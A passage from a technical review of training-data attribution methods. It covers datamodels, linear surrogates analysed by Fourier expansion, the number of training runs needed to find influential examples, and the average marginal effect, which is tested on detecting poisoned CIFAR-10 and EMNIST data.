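which here is one fifth of the unexplained variance. One fifth would be a small price if most of the variance were explainable, but on CIFAR-10 most of it is noise. A fifth of Vary and colleagues' noise ratio of 3.43 is 0.69, so the unpenalised fit would lose more than two thirds of everything there was to predict, even if the true relationship were perfectly linear. Halving that loss without a penalty would take about 550,000 networks. LASSO gets there more cheaply by setting most of the weights to zero.

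### What a correlation above 0.99 measures

The best-known result about datamodels is that their predictions correlate with the true margins at above 0.99. The table of estimators lists a correlation of only 0.32 for LASSO. Both figures are correct for CIFAR-10, but they differ in three ways.

The difference in pool size accounts for a small part of the gap, since the lower figure comes from 100,000 networks and the higher one from 300,000.

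Averaging matters much more. For the higher figure, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each test subset and compared the datamodel's predictions with the networks' mean margin. At Vary and colleagues' noise ratio, even a perfect surrogate would correlate at only about 0.48 with single runs, but at 0.98 with the mean of 100. Averaging is legitimate because a datamodel is supposed to predict the mean, but the lower figure is more relevant to how one particular network will behave.

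The higher figure also pools all the test pictures into a single correlation. Some pictures are easy and have large margins whatever the subset, while others are hard and have small or negative ones. A surrogate gets credit for knowing this even if it knows nothing about the training data. Suppose the average margin varies eight times as much from picture to picture as it does from subset to subset for a given picture. A surrogate that ignored the subset and always predicted each picture's average would then have a pooled correlation of

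8 / √(8² + 1²) = 0.992

with every one of its weights at zero.

So the pooled figure alone is weak evidence that the weights are right. Ilyas and colleagues also plot three randomly chosen test pictures, and the predictions rise with the true margins within each one, which a surrogate with no weights could not achieve. The average of 0.32 is more informative because it covers every test picture and does not depend on telling easy pictures from hard ones. Dividing it by the ceiling of 0.48 suggests a correlation of about 0.67 with the average margin on a given picture. This estimate is rough because it mixes rank and ordinary correlations and takes the noise ratio from another set of experiments, and a pool of 300,000 should do better. A correlation of 0.67 would still make the surrogate useful, though much less exact than 0.99 suggests.

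### Removing chosen pictures

People who use attributions usually want to know the effect of removing a few specific examples from the full training set, and random halves of the set are of little practical interest to them. A linear datamodel predicts that the margin will drop by the sum of the removed examples' weights.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 300 CIFAR-10 pictures and 100 FMoW images. For each one, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training pictures (up to 640 for FMoW) and retrained. Some of the removed sets contained the pictures with the largest positive datamodel weights, and some those with the most negative. Others were chosen by rival methods, namely influence functions and TracIn, which both use gradients, and the distance between pictures in a trained network's internal representation. To reduce noise, they retrained 20 times per set, or 10 for the rival methods'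 sets on CIFAR-10, and compared the mean with that of networks trained on the full training set. The sets chosen by datamodel weight alone would require up to 78,000 CIFAR-10 training runs, about a quarter as many as the original pool.

Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.94. These figures are also pooled, but differences between the pictures' starting margins do not inflate them, because each effect is a change from the picture's own margin on the full training set. The range of set sizes does still raise the correlations, since removing 1,280 important pictures will nearly always change the margin more than removing 10. Ilyas and colleagues report even higher correlations within each way of selecting the sets, and plots for five individual pictures show the same nearly linear relationship.

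The result is stronger because the datamodels had to extrapolate. The CIFAR-10 datamodels were fitted to networks trained on 25,000 pictures, while the test networks were trained on at least 48,720. If most training pictures had close substitutes, weights estimated from half-size subsets would have been badly wrong for the full set.

Several further tests looked for a breaking point:

- Removing up to 10,240 pictures, a fifth of the training set, left more of the variation unexplained, but the overall correlation stayed high.
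- Removing up to 2,560 randomly chosen pictures with a weight of zero had a negligible effect on the margin, as the datamodels predicted. LASSO's zeros were therefore mostly not effects that it had missed.
- Predictions were less accurate for sets that TracIn and influence functions had singled out as harmful to the classification, though still well correlated.
- The same datamodels predicted the effects on ResNet-18 networks, which had played no part in the fit, with some loss of accuracy.

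The last of these could save compute, because a researcher may not need to retrain a larger network at all if weights from a small one carry over to it. But ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 have similar architectures and were trained on the same images with the same settings, so this transfer is less demanding than the one a large model would need.

### How few pictures a prediction depends on

Ilyas and colleagues also used the removal experiments to measure how fragile individual predictions are. They defined a test picture's data support as the smallest set of training pictures whose removal makes the average margin negative, so that networks misclassify the picture on average. Finding this set exactly would require retraining on every possible subset. With a linear datamodel, the best candidate set of size k is the k pictures with the largest weights. They therefore tested only eight sizes, from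 10 to 1,280, and trained 20 networks for each, or 160 per test picture. They then interpolated between the sizes to find where the average margin crosses zero.

These estimates were slightly too low. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the estimated number of training pictures and retrained, the retrained models misclassified only 67% of the test pictures on average. Removing 20% more raised this to 92%, so they added 20% to all their estimates.

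For a fifth of the 300 test pictures, removing fewer than 40 training pictures was enough. Ilyas and colleagues give two figures for the median. In their summary of results, they report that half the test pictures flip after fewer than 200 training pictures are removed, while in the detailed results they give 250 or fewer. They equate both figures with 0.4% of the training set, which is right for 200, but 250 would be 0.5%. The extra 20% may explain the gap, since it turns 200 into 240. The conference version repeats the figure of 200 but misprints it as 4% of the training set.

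Both figures are small for a class with 5,000 training pictures. They are also upper bounds, because there might be a smaller set that the datamodel did not suggest. The rival methods gave much looser bounds. The best of them had to remove over 600 training pictures to flip a fifth of the test pictures, compared with 40 for the datamodels. This comparison is probably the most convincing evidence for the datamodels, because it depends on actual retraining and not on a correlation.

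Mislabelling training pictures does more damage than removing them. When Ilyas and colleagues kept the highest-weight pictures but labelled them with the most likely incorrect class, 35 were enough to flip the prediction for half the test pictures.

A user who already has the datamodels can estimate data support without retraining by adding up the largest weights until their sum exceeds the picture's average margin. These estimates correlated highly with the results of the full search.

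The training pictures with the largest weights also tend to look like the test picture. Ilyas and colleagues used this to search for leakage, where a test picture shows the same scene as a training picture and so makes the classifier appear to generalise better than it does. They showed nine annotators each CIFAR-10 test picture beside training pictures chosen by datamodel weight. For about 10% of the test set, more than half the annotators picked out a training picture as the same scene. FMoW images come with coordinates, so they could check the method there without human judgement. Choosing the ten training images with the largest weights turned up more of those taken near the test image than choosing by distance in a network's internal representation did.

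### How α changes the weights

All of these results depend on α. A weight is approximately the average change in the margin from adding a training picture to a random subset of the chosen size, and this average can differ greatly between small and large subsets.

Suppose a classifier gets a test picture right, with an output of 1, if its training set contains at least one of several near-duplicates, and otherwise has an output of 0. Adding one near-duplicate makes a difference only if all the others are missing. If there are k of them and each is present with probability α, the weight of each is (1 − α)^(k−1):

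| α | Weight of each of 3 | Weight of each of 10 | Predicted effect of removing all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 3.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.000004 | 0.00004 |

The true effect of removing all ten from the full training set is 1. At α = 0.5 the datamodel predicts almost none of this effect, because a random half of the data nearly always contains a near-duplicate. At α = 0.1 it predicts nearly four times the true effect. Averaging the weights evenly over all values of α from 0 to 1 gives each near-duplicate its Shapley value of 0.1, which makes the total correct. But that would require training networks on subsets of many sizes.

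Small subsets, by contrast, make it harder to detect training pictures that help only in combination. If a classifier needs two particular pictures together, adding one helps only when the other is present, so each has a weight of α. That weight is 0.75 in the largest subsets and 0.1 in the smallest, where it is much harder to distinguish from the other influences on the margin.

Ilyas and colleagues also conclude, by a less formal argument, that a low α suits predictions that rest on large groups of training examples and a high α suits those that rest on a few. They tested this in a simulation with 125 data points and 150 yes-or-no features, using ordinary linear regression in place of a neural network. Low-α datamodels best predicted the effect of removing every data point with a common feature, while high-α datamodels were better for rare features. For one CIFAR-10 test picture, the datamodel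 at α = 0.1 found a set of near-duplicates that the one at α = 0.5 missed. For other pictures, the datamodel at α = 0.5 found near-duplicates that the one at α = 0.1 missed.

A low α also means studying a worse classifier. CIFAR-10 networks trained on a tenth of the data get 28% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 7% for those trained on all of it, so they may depend on their training data differently from the classifier a user cares about.

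No single value of α worked best everywhere. The removal correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 came from α = 0.5, and the correlation of 0.90 on FMoW came from α = 0.75. Other values also gave strong correlations but were better or worse for particular kinds of removal. Ilyas and colleagues have no theory for choosing α, and trying a second value requires training a second pool of networks.

### Other limits

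Sharing one pool of networks among all the test pictures saves a great deal of training, but it also correlates the errors in their datamodels. A network that happens to be unusually good at one picture of a dog is likely to be unusually good at others, so random errors will shift the datamodels of all the dog pictures in the same direction. Two datamodels can therefore agree partly because they contain the same mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that regression methods designed for correlated outputs might correct for this.

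The weights also come without confidence intervals, so a user cannot tell whether a small weight reflects a real effect. Refitting the regression with only the pictures that LASSO selects as variables, as LIME does with words and superpixels, might require fewer networks, but the usual formulas for confidence intervals fail when the same data are used both to select the variables and to estimate their weights. Drawing subsets uniformly at random may also be wasteful. Ilyas and colleagues propose using the results from earlier subsets to choose later ones, but they did not try it.

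*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* acknowledges that it has very little justification for the linear form. Training a network takes hundreds of small steps, each of which depends on all the steps before it, so it is not obvious why each picture should add a fixed amount to the final margin. The paper leaves it to future work to explain why a weighted sum predicts the outcome so well.

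## When a linear fit is accurate and what it leaves out

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation later the same year in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. They treat the output as an unknown function f of the mask and work out how far any such function is from a weighted sum. Because the algebra doesn't depend on how networks learn, it also applies to masks over the sentences of a prompt.

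They keep each unit independently with probability α, whereas Ilyas and colleagues keep an exact fraction α of the units. With thousands of units, the two schemes are nearly the same. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) covers datamodels with any sampling scheme that makes all subsets of the same size equally likely, which includes both of these.

### Single-unit effects and interactions

The first step is to rescale each entry of the mask so that it has mean 0 and variance 1:

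zᵢ = (vᵢ − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Any function of the mask, however complicated, then has exactly one expansion of the form

f(v) = c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

which continues up to the product of all d units. This is the function's Fourier expansion. The constant c₀ is the average output, the terms with one z are single-unit effects, and all the others are interactions.

The terms are uncorrelated with one another over random masks, so the variance of f is the sum of all the squared coefficients except c₀². A linear surrogate can match the constant and the single-unit terms exactly. It can do nothing about the interactions, because no weighted sum of single units is correlated with them. Theorem 2.2 of Saunshi and colleagues follows directly. The best linear surrogate has

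wᵢ = cᵢ / √(α(1 − α)) and b = c₀ − α Σᵢ wᵢ

and its approximation error is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the interactions.

They also show that wᵢ equals unit i's average influence, which is the output with the unit minus the output without it, averaged over random subsets of the other units. Ilyas and colleagues had proved this only for α = 0.5 with a ridge penalty. The result holds no matter how poorly the surrogate's weighted sum predicts the output.

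With unlimited evaluations, a ridge penalty divides every weight by 1 + λ/(α(1 − α)), and a LASSO penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ/(2α(1 − α)), stopping at zero.

### Two copies of the same picture

Suppose a training set contains two copies of a picture, and the output is 1 unless both are missing, as with the two redundant sentences in the first section. At α = 0.5, each z is 1 if its copy is present and −1 if it is absent, and the expansion is

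f = 0.75 + 0.25z₁ + 0.25z₂ − 0.25z₁z₂

| Copies kept | Output | Best linear prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| First only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The two single-unit terms and the interaction each contribute 1/16 to the variance, so the linear surrogate explains two thirds of it. Each copy gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

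But removing one copy from the full training set changes nothing, because the other copy is still present. The weight is correct as an average over cases where the other copy is missing half the time, so using it to predict this removal is a mistake. The surrogate does correctly predict that removing both copies lowers the output by 1.

The quality of the fit also depends on α. For this function, R² is 2(1 − α)/(2 − α), which falls from 0.95 at α = 0.1 to 0.40 at α = 0.75 and 0.18 at α = 0.9. If the output required both pictures, R² would instead rise with α, from 0.18 at α = 0.1 to 0.95 at α = 0.9.

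Heidari and colleagues plot a unit's average influence as a curve over α. The value at α = 1 is the unit's leave-one-out effect, which is the effect of removing it from the full training set. For a duplicate picture, the curve is the straight line 1 − α, so the leave-one-out effect is 0. Without interactions the curve is flat, so a weight that clearly changes between two values of α is a sign of interactions. A flat curve does not rule them out, because interactions can cancel.

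### Noise stability

None of this explains why the interactions should be small for a real network. Saunshi and colleagues base their answer on noise stability, which measures how similar the output remains when part of the training set changes. Draw a random mask v, then make a second mask v′ by copying each entry of v with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. The noise stability is

h(ρ) = E[f(v) f(v′)] = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

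where Bₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms with k units. Each zᵢ has a correlation of ρ with its value in the second mask, so a product of k of them has a correlation of ρᵏ. Interactions among many units therefore fade fastest. At ρ = 0.5, single-unit terms keep half their contribution and three-unit terms keep an eighth.

Since interactions keep at most a share ρ² of their contribution, a stable output has little room for them:

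(sum of squared interactions) / E[f²] ≤ (1 − h(ρ)/h(1)) / (1 − ρ²)

Saunshi and colleagues expect test behaviour to be stable because two overlapping training sets share a common core and differ only in their random additions. When the core is large, the additions should matter little. This is plausible, but they do not prove it for neural networks.

A linear surrogate can also have a low normalised error while explaining little of the output's variation, because the bound divides by E[f²], which includes the squared average output. A nearly constant output therefore has a low error even if its variation is entirely due to interactions. For the two copies, the normalised error is only 1/12, although the linear surrogate misses a third of the variance. With ten copies at α = 0.5, at least one is present in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible combinations. The normalised error is then about 0.001,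 but the linear surrogate explains only 1% of the variance. Saunshi and colleagues note that their linear approximations include constant functions.

### Measuring linearity without fitting a datamodel

A researcher can use the expansion of h(ρ) to measure the approximation error directly. They train networks on pairs of overlapping subsets, multiply the two outputs in each pair and average the products to estimate h at 0, ρ and 2ρ. Fitting a quadratic to these values gives estimates of B₀ and B₁. They then estimate h(1), which is the sum of all the Bₖ, and subtract B₀ and B₁ to get the error of the best linear surrogate.

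For the two copies, the true values are h(0) = 0.5625, h(0.1) = 0.575625 and h(0.2) = 0.59. The quadratic through these three points is 0.5625 + 0.125ρ + 0.0625ρ². Since h(1) = 0.75, the approximation error is 0.75 − 0.5625 − 0.125 = 0.0625, or 1/16, as before.

Real estimates of h are noisy, and the fit amplifies the noise. Because the three points are close together, an error of 0.01 in h(0.1) would shift the estimate of B₁ by 0.2, which is more than B₁'s true value. Spacing the points further apart reduces this problem but lets higher-order interactions distort the quadratic. The best compromise for a target accuracy ε is a ρ of about √ε, which takes O(1/ε³) training runs.

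That formula does not depend on the size of the training set. Fitting the regression to the same accuracy can take O(d/ε²) runs, or fewer if the weights are sparse. If the unknown constants are similar, the estimator needs fewer runs than the regression whenever d is greater than 1/ε. But it produces only one number per test picture and no attributions. The two networks in a pair also need separate random seeds, even at ρ = 1, because squaring a single network's output would count training noise as interaction.

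Saunshi and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They reduced the training set to 10,000 images and trained networks on random halves of it. These networks were about 71% accurate. For each value of ρ, they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks on each subset, 12,000 in total. The main estimates used ρ = 0.1 and 0.2, so they needed 24,000 networks, or about 200 hours of processor time at 30 seconds per network.

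That is more than twice the number of training pictures, so the experiment does not show a saving in runs over regression. The saving should appear with much larger training sets, since the number of runs would not have to grow with them.

Almost half the test pictures had a normalised error below 0.1. The estimates for individual pictures were still somewhat noisy, since those from two different sets of ρ values had a rank correlation of about 0.8.

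The fit was much worse for pictures near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. Some of this is probably an artefact of dividing the error by E[f²]. Suppose two pictures both have margins with a variance of 1, half of it due to interactions. The normalised error is 0.5 for the picture with an average margin of 0 and 0.05 for the one with an average margin of 3, even though R² is 0.5 for both.

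Some separate evidence suggests that linear surrogates can fail near decision boundaries. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, trained a small network on different subsets of examples from near its decision boundary. Certain combinations of examples flipped the prediction for a test point. A linear surrogate missed these changes, but a kernel surrogate, which bases its prediction on the most similar masks already evaluated, captured them. The experiment illustrates this for only one test point.

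### When the effects of a group do not add up

Interactions matter most to someone who wants to remove a whole group of units. Saunshi and colleagues show that removing a group G from a random training set lowers the output on average by

α Σ wᵢ + a correction for interactions within G

where the sum runs over the units in G. The factor α is there because a random subset already lacks each unit with probability 1 − α. For the two copies at α = 0.5, the weights predict an average drop of 0.5, but the true drop is 0.75.

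The correction can be as large as (1 − α)^(−|G|/2) times the square root of the approximation error. For a group of 20 at α = 0.5, the first factor is 1,024, so this bound guarantees almost nothing for large groups, even when the surrogate's average error is small.

A threshold function shows that this can really happen. Suppose a network classifies a test picture correctly only if its training set contains more than half of 101 related pictures, and α = 0.75. A random training set has about 76 of them, so losing one almost never matters, but losing many does:

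| Related pictures removed | True average drop | Drop predicted from the weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000025 | 0.00000034 | 75 |
| 20 | 0.0057 | 0.00000068 | 8,400 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.0000014 | 680,000 |

For k removed pictures, Saunshi and colleagues give the ratio as at least (2(1 − α))^(−(k−1))/k, which grows exponentially with k. This bound is 51 at k = 10, which is consistent with the table. At k = 20 it is 26,000, which is too high because their proof relies on an approximation that is accurate only when the removed pictures are a small share of the related pictures.

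The removal experiments of Ilyas and colleagues showed nothing like this, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest that the margin may be the reason. They replace the hard threshold with a smooth one:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − ½)))

where a is the fraction of the related pictures present and s sets the steepness. The probability levels off near 1, so the first few removals seem harmless. The log-odds are s(a − ½), which never level off and are exactly linear in the mask. A datamodel fitted to them would predict the removal of any group perfectly.

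This is a good reason to prefer log-odds to probabilities, but the example works so neatly because it assumes that the evidence adds up before it becomes a probability. Log-odds can correct for an output that levels off, but not for redundancy in the training data, such as the two copies. If the probability is 0.9 with at least one copy present and 0.1 with neither, the log-odds are 2.2 and −2.2. This is the same pattern on a different scale, so R² is still two thirds.

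### Later theory and tests

Zhang and colleagues give a formula that connects datamodel weights with influence functions. An influence function estimates how the output would respond to a very small change in how much one unit counts in training, starting from the full training set. Write gᵢ for that response and Hᵢⱼ for how much it changes as unit j counts for more. If higher-order effects are small, then

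wᵢ ≈ gᵢ − (1 − α) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ + (½ − α) Hᵢᵢ

For the two copies, gᵢ is 0 and H₁₂ is −1, so the formula correctly gives a weight of 1 − α, whereas an influence function would give 0. When H is close to zero the two methods agree, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on a binary classification problem where the output was nearly linear. The correlation with the true leave-one-out effects was 0.98 for linear surrogate weights and 0.97 for influence functions.

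They also found a case where the linear fit became inaccurate during training. A two-layer transformer learned to calculate a² + b² + ab modulo 97. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the curvature of its loss rose steadily and the LDS of a linear surrogate fell to 0.01. The LDS stayed roughly constant under two training methods that limit curvature. Training noise could also lower the LDS, especially since each subset kept 90% of the data, so the subsets differed little. But a kernel surrogate fit well under all three training methods, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

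The kernel surrogate's advantage was smaller on other problems. Its LDS was 0.54 against 0.43 when the units were example problems about coin flips in a language model's prompt, and 0.80 against 0.76 when they were robot tasks in reinforcement learning.

Heidari and colleagues tested linearity on problems where they could train on every possible subset, which eliminated sampling error. One was modular arithmetic with eight groups of training examples and 256 subsets. They trained with three random seeds and measured the best linear fit throughout training. Interactions accounted for up to 66% of the variance partway through training and 22% at the end. Two halves of the hardest examples reinforced each other around the time the model learned to solve such problems, and later became redundant. A linear surrogate that fits a finished model well may therefore fit an earlier checkpoint badly.

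Two of their other tests used simple classifiers that give the same result every time, which rules out training noise. Each test divided the training examples into ten groups. With half the subsets observed, linear surrogates had an R² of 0.52 for news articles and 0.60 for activity recognition from sensor data, while surrogates that allow interactions reached 0.99 and 0.85. These results do not contradict the much better linear fits for single pictures among 50,000, because each group here is about a tenth of the training data, and each group of news articles holds roughly a third or a half of all the examples of one class.

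The clearest test of redundancy used small transformers that had to combine several relations to answer a question. Answering the question required two relations, each taught by three interchangeable groups of training examples, and the other 18 groups were irrelevant to it. If the output depended only on whether the training set covered both relations, the best linear surrogate would have an R² of 0.40, calculated from the Fourier coefficients at α = 0.5. The measured R² was 0.31 with 512 subsets and 0.33 with 1,024. This small improvement is consistent with most of the error being approximation error. With the same increase in subsets, the R² of the best surrogate with interactions rose from 0.85 to 0.93.

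The linear surrogate also poorly predicted the effect of removing a single group from the full training set. Its typical error was 1.18 in log-probability, compared with 0.56 for a surrogate that only counted the groups. Removing one of three interchangeable groups has little effect, but the linear surrogate gives each of them a substantial weight, as it does with the two copies.

A linear surrogate that predicts poorly can still be useful for choosing data. In a version with 12 groups, Heidari and colleagues used several methods to pick the best four groups for each question. The linear surrogate's first choice covered every required relation in 65% of cases. The figure was 10% for exact leave-one-out effects, which were all zero because every relation had a second source. It was 100% for a surrogate with interactions among up to three groups.

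Summed influence function scores have a similar weakness. A 2019 study, described in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), found that these sums can rank the effects of removing different groups well but be far off on the size of those effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples, so a second example similar to one already chosen can count for less.

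## How many training runs it takes to find influential examples

Even when interactions between examples are negligible, a researcher has to estimate each example's weight from noisy training runs. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how small an example's effect is compared with the noise.

### The basic count

Suppose a researcher trains m networks on random halves of the training set and wants to know the effect τ of one example on the output. About half the runs contain the example and half do not. If the output has a standard deviation of σ from run to run, the mean of each half has a variance of σ²/(m/2). The difference between the two means therefore has a variance of 4σ²/m, and its standard error is

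2σ/√m

For the effect to equal z standard errors, the researcher needs

m = (2zσ/τ)²

With σ = 1, τ = 0.01 and z = 3, the count is 600², or 360,000 runs. If the effect is ten times smaller, the count is a hundred times larger, or 36 million. The effect of a single training example tends to shrink as the dataset grows, according to *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023).

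The same runs can be used to estimate the effect of every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this difference of means before datamodels existed. They point out that measuring the leave-one-out effects of 50,000 examples separately, each to within 0.1, would take millions of runs, because a run that leaves out one example provides information about that example only. If the output is whether the network is right, σ is at most 0.5, so by the formula above, 100 runs on random halves give a standard error of at most 0.1 for each of the 50,000 examples.

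A search through many examples needs a stricter z than a test of one. Among 50,000 examples with no effect at all, about 135 would land more than three standard errors from zero by chance. Getting the expected number of false alarms down to one takes a z of about 4.3, or 740,000 runs in the example above. In general, the largest of N chance deviations is about √(2 ln N) standard errors, so the count becomes roughly

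m ≈ 8σ² ln N / τ²

The number of training runs grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 50,000 examples to 500,000 adds only about a fifth to the count if τ stays the same.

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and looked for training images that changed the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. ImageNet has about 64 million same-class pairs of training and test images. For a yes-or-no output, such as whether a network classifies the test image correctly, the standard error is at most 0.024. The 0.15 threshold is therefore about six standard errors, and chance should produce almost no false pairs. Their general error bound gives a looser limit of 0.049, which would make the threshold only three standard errors and allow tens of thousands of false pairs.

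### Where the noise comes from

σ includes everything that differs between runs apart from the example in question: the random initial parameters, the order of the data and the presence or absence of all the other examples. When researchers use only a few runs per example, this noise can hide the effect completely. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out scores between runs that differed only in initialisation, data order or batch size, and the reported correlations were all below 0.15.

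Regression can remove the part of the error in an example's estimated influence that comes from other examples. By chance, the runs that contain one example will also include some other influential example slightly more often than the remaining runs do, and a difference of means mixes the two effects. Regression estimates both effects together and subtracts the second. It cannot remove the error from interactions between examples or from the randomness of training.

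How much this helps depends on the model. The noise ratios that Vary and colleagues measured, quoted in the first section, determine how σ² divides between the two sources. The last column below assumes that the output is exactly linear and that regression has already estimated all the other weights perfectly, so it is a best case:

| Model and dataset | Variance from training randomness | Runs for τ = 0.01σ, z = 3, difference of means | Same, after perfect regression |
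|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 77% | 360,000 | 279,000 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 28% | 360,000 | 101,000 |
| BERT on QNLI | 16% | 360,000 | 57,000 |

The two language models are probably less noisy partly because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters. The ratios may be higher for pretraining from scratch.

Fixing one source of randomness may not reduce the variation between training runs much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) trained 4,000 networks for 64 epochs, varying only the initialisation, and test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158%. Varying the data order and augmentation as well gave 0.160%. After only 4 epochs, fixing the data order and augmentation reduced the standard deviation from 0.45% to 0.38%. In an image generator, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that the noise added during training could alone reproduce 77% of the full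 standard deviation in image quality, initialisation 67% and data order 51%. If these sources were independent and additive, their combined standard deviation would be 14% larger than the one observed. Both experiments measured overall performance, so the proportions may differ for the output on a single test example.

Another option is to fix all the randomness. *MAGIC* (2025) studies how the data affected one specific model, holding the initialisation and data order constant so that the output varies only with the training data. This removes the seed's contribution to σ but doesn't necessarily make the output easier to predict. If dropping a few examples changes the course of training as much as a new seed would, the variation remains as interactions between examples, which a linear surrogate misses.

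A researcher who varies the seed should also draw a new subset for every run, because training R networks on each subset averages out some training noise but leaves fewer subsets. To estimate a difference of means with the same precision, training five networks per subset would take 1.9 times as many runs on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as many on QNLI as training one. Repeats are useful for scoring attributions because they show how large the noise is. Vary and colleagues show that two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. The error of the corrected score shrinks as 1/√m, whereas the error from plain averaging shrinks only as 1/m^(1/3), even with the best choice of R.

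All of this concerns the average output. An example could make training succeed in some runs and fail in others without changing the average, and comparing averages would then miss its effect, however many runs were used. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore defines influence as the change in the whole distribution of outcomes. *f-INE* (2025) defines it as how easily one can tell runs with the example from runs without it.

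### How sparsity changes the count

LASSO needs far fewer runs than least squares if only k of the N examples have an effect. Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proved that its success depends on a threshold. For a table of independent Gaussian entries, *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) gives the threshold as

m = 2k ln(N − k)

For large problems, LASSO almost always finds the right k examples with more runs than this and almost always fails with fewer. With 50 influential examples among 50,000, the threshold is about 1,080 runs.

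This figure depends on several conditions, one of which is that the columns of the table are not strongly correlated. *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) argues that with strongly correlated columns, any fast algorithm probably needs a number of samples proportional to k² (or to N, if that is smaller). Researchers who draw their own masks can meet this condition by including each example independently, an option most users of LASSO do not have.

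The more restrictive condition is that the effects must be large compared with the noise. The error bound for LASSO has the form

total error ≤ C · (noise) · √(k ln N / m)

where the total error is the square root of the summed squared errors of all the weights. Suppose the k effects all have size τ and the researcher wants each one to within a fixed fraction of τ. The allowed total error is then proportional to τ√k. When this is substituted into the bound, k cancels, and m is proportional to

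(noise)² · ln N / τ²

which has the same form as the count for a difference of means. The k ln N rule therefore gives the right order of magnitude only when effects are strong. Comparing it with the earlier formula puts the crossover at an effect of about 2/√k noise standard deviations, or 0.28 for k = 50. At τ = 0.01, the researcher still needs hundreds of thousands of runs, however sparse the weights are.

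### The average marginal effect

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, built an attribution method around the k log N rule. They define an example's average marginal effect, or AME, as the average change in the output from adding it to a random subset of the others:

AMEᵢ = E[f(S with i) − f(S)]

Each run draws its subset S by picking an inclusion rate α at random, usually from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then including each example with probability α. Datamodels use the same α for every run, and an example's effect can disappear if that α is the wrong one. In a CIFAR-10 case from Lin and colleagues, an attacker had poisoned 50 training pictures by adding a small red square and a false label. Removing up to half the training set at random did not change the network's response to the red square, because enough poisoned pictures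 remained. The response changed only as the subset shrank from 50% to 10% of the data.

Mixing inclusion rates creates a problem for the regression. A run with α = 0.8 contains more of everything, so the columns of a table of zeros and ones would be correlated. Lin and colleagues replace the entries with

1/(α√v) if the example is present, and −1/((1 − α)√v) if it is absent

where v is the average of 1/(α(1 − α)) over the possible rates. Every column then has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. The weights of the best linear fit are exactly AMEᵢ/√v, and LASSO estimates them.

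Mixing the rates makes each run slightly less informative. For a difference of means, the variance is vσ²/m. At a fixed α of 0.5, v is 4, which gives the earlier formula. For the four rates above, v is 5.2, so the same precision takes 30% more runs. Mixing is usually worth the extra runs. With the same number of runs on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the method found 78.9% of the poisoned data sources with mixed rates and 7.8% with α fixed at 0.5.

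Lin and colleagues prove that, for some choice of the penalty λ, a number of runs proportional to k log N is enough to reach a given accuracy. The theorem does not identify this λ, so they choose it by cross-validation. They also use knockoffs to control false positives. For each real example, they add a fake one to the regression, which appears in each run's mask at the same rate as the real one but is never used in training. Fake examples cannot affect the output, so the weights they receive show how large a weight can get by chance.

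### Shapley values for training data

If α is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the AME is the Shapley value. Calculating it exactly takes 2ᴺ training runs, one for each subset of the N examples, according to Lin and colleagues. That is about a million runs for 20 examples, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) instead gives N! fine-tuning runs, one for each ordering of the examples, but each subset needs only one run, whatever order its examples were added in. Lin and colleagues report that the best earlier approximation needed a number of runs proportional to N log log N.

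Their method reduces this to k log N if the Shapley values are sparse and adding data never lowers the output. Because v grows without bound as α approaches 0 or 1, they draw α between ε and 1 − ε. The total difference between the AME and the Shapley values is then at most 4ε + 2√(2ε). At ε = 0.01 this bound is 0.32, which is large for values that add up to at most 1. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.09 and raises v only from 9.4 to 13.8.

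The Shapley value can be much larger than the average effect at α = 0.5, although Feldman and Zhang suggest that the two are close because most subsets of a large dataset contain about half its examples. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, including the small sizes that few subsets have. For the ten near-duplicates in the section on datamodels, it is about 50 times the weight at α = 0.5.

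### Finding poisoned examples

Lin and colleagues tested the AME mainly on poisoned data, where they knew the right answer. In some experiments the units were single pictures. In others they were whole sources, such as all the characters written by one person or all the images from one web address. Precision is the share of selected units that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned units that the method found. The run counts follow from the formula m = c·k·log₂N and the values of c that Lin and colleagues report:

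| Dataset | Units N | Poisoned k | Training | Runs | Precision | Recall |
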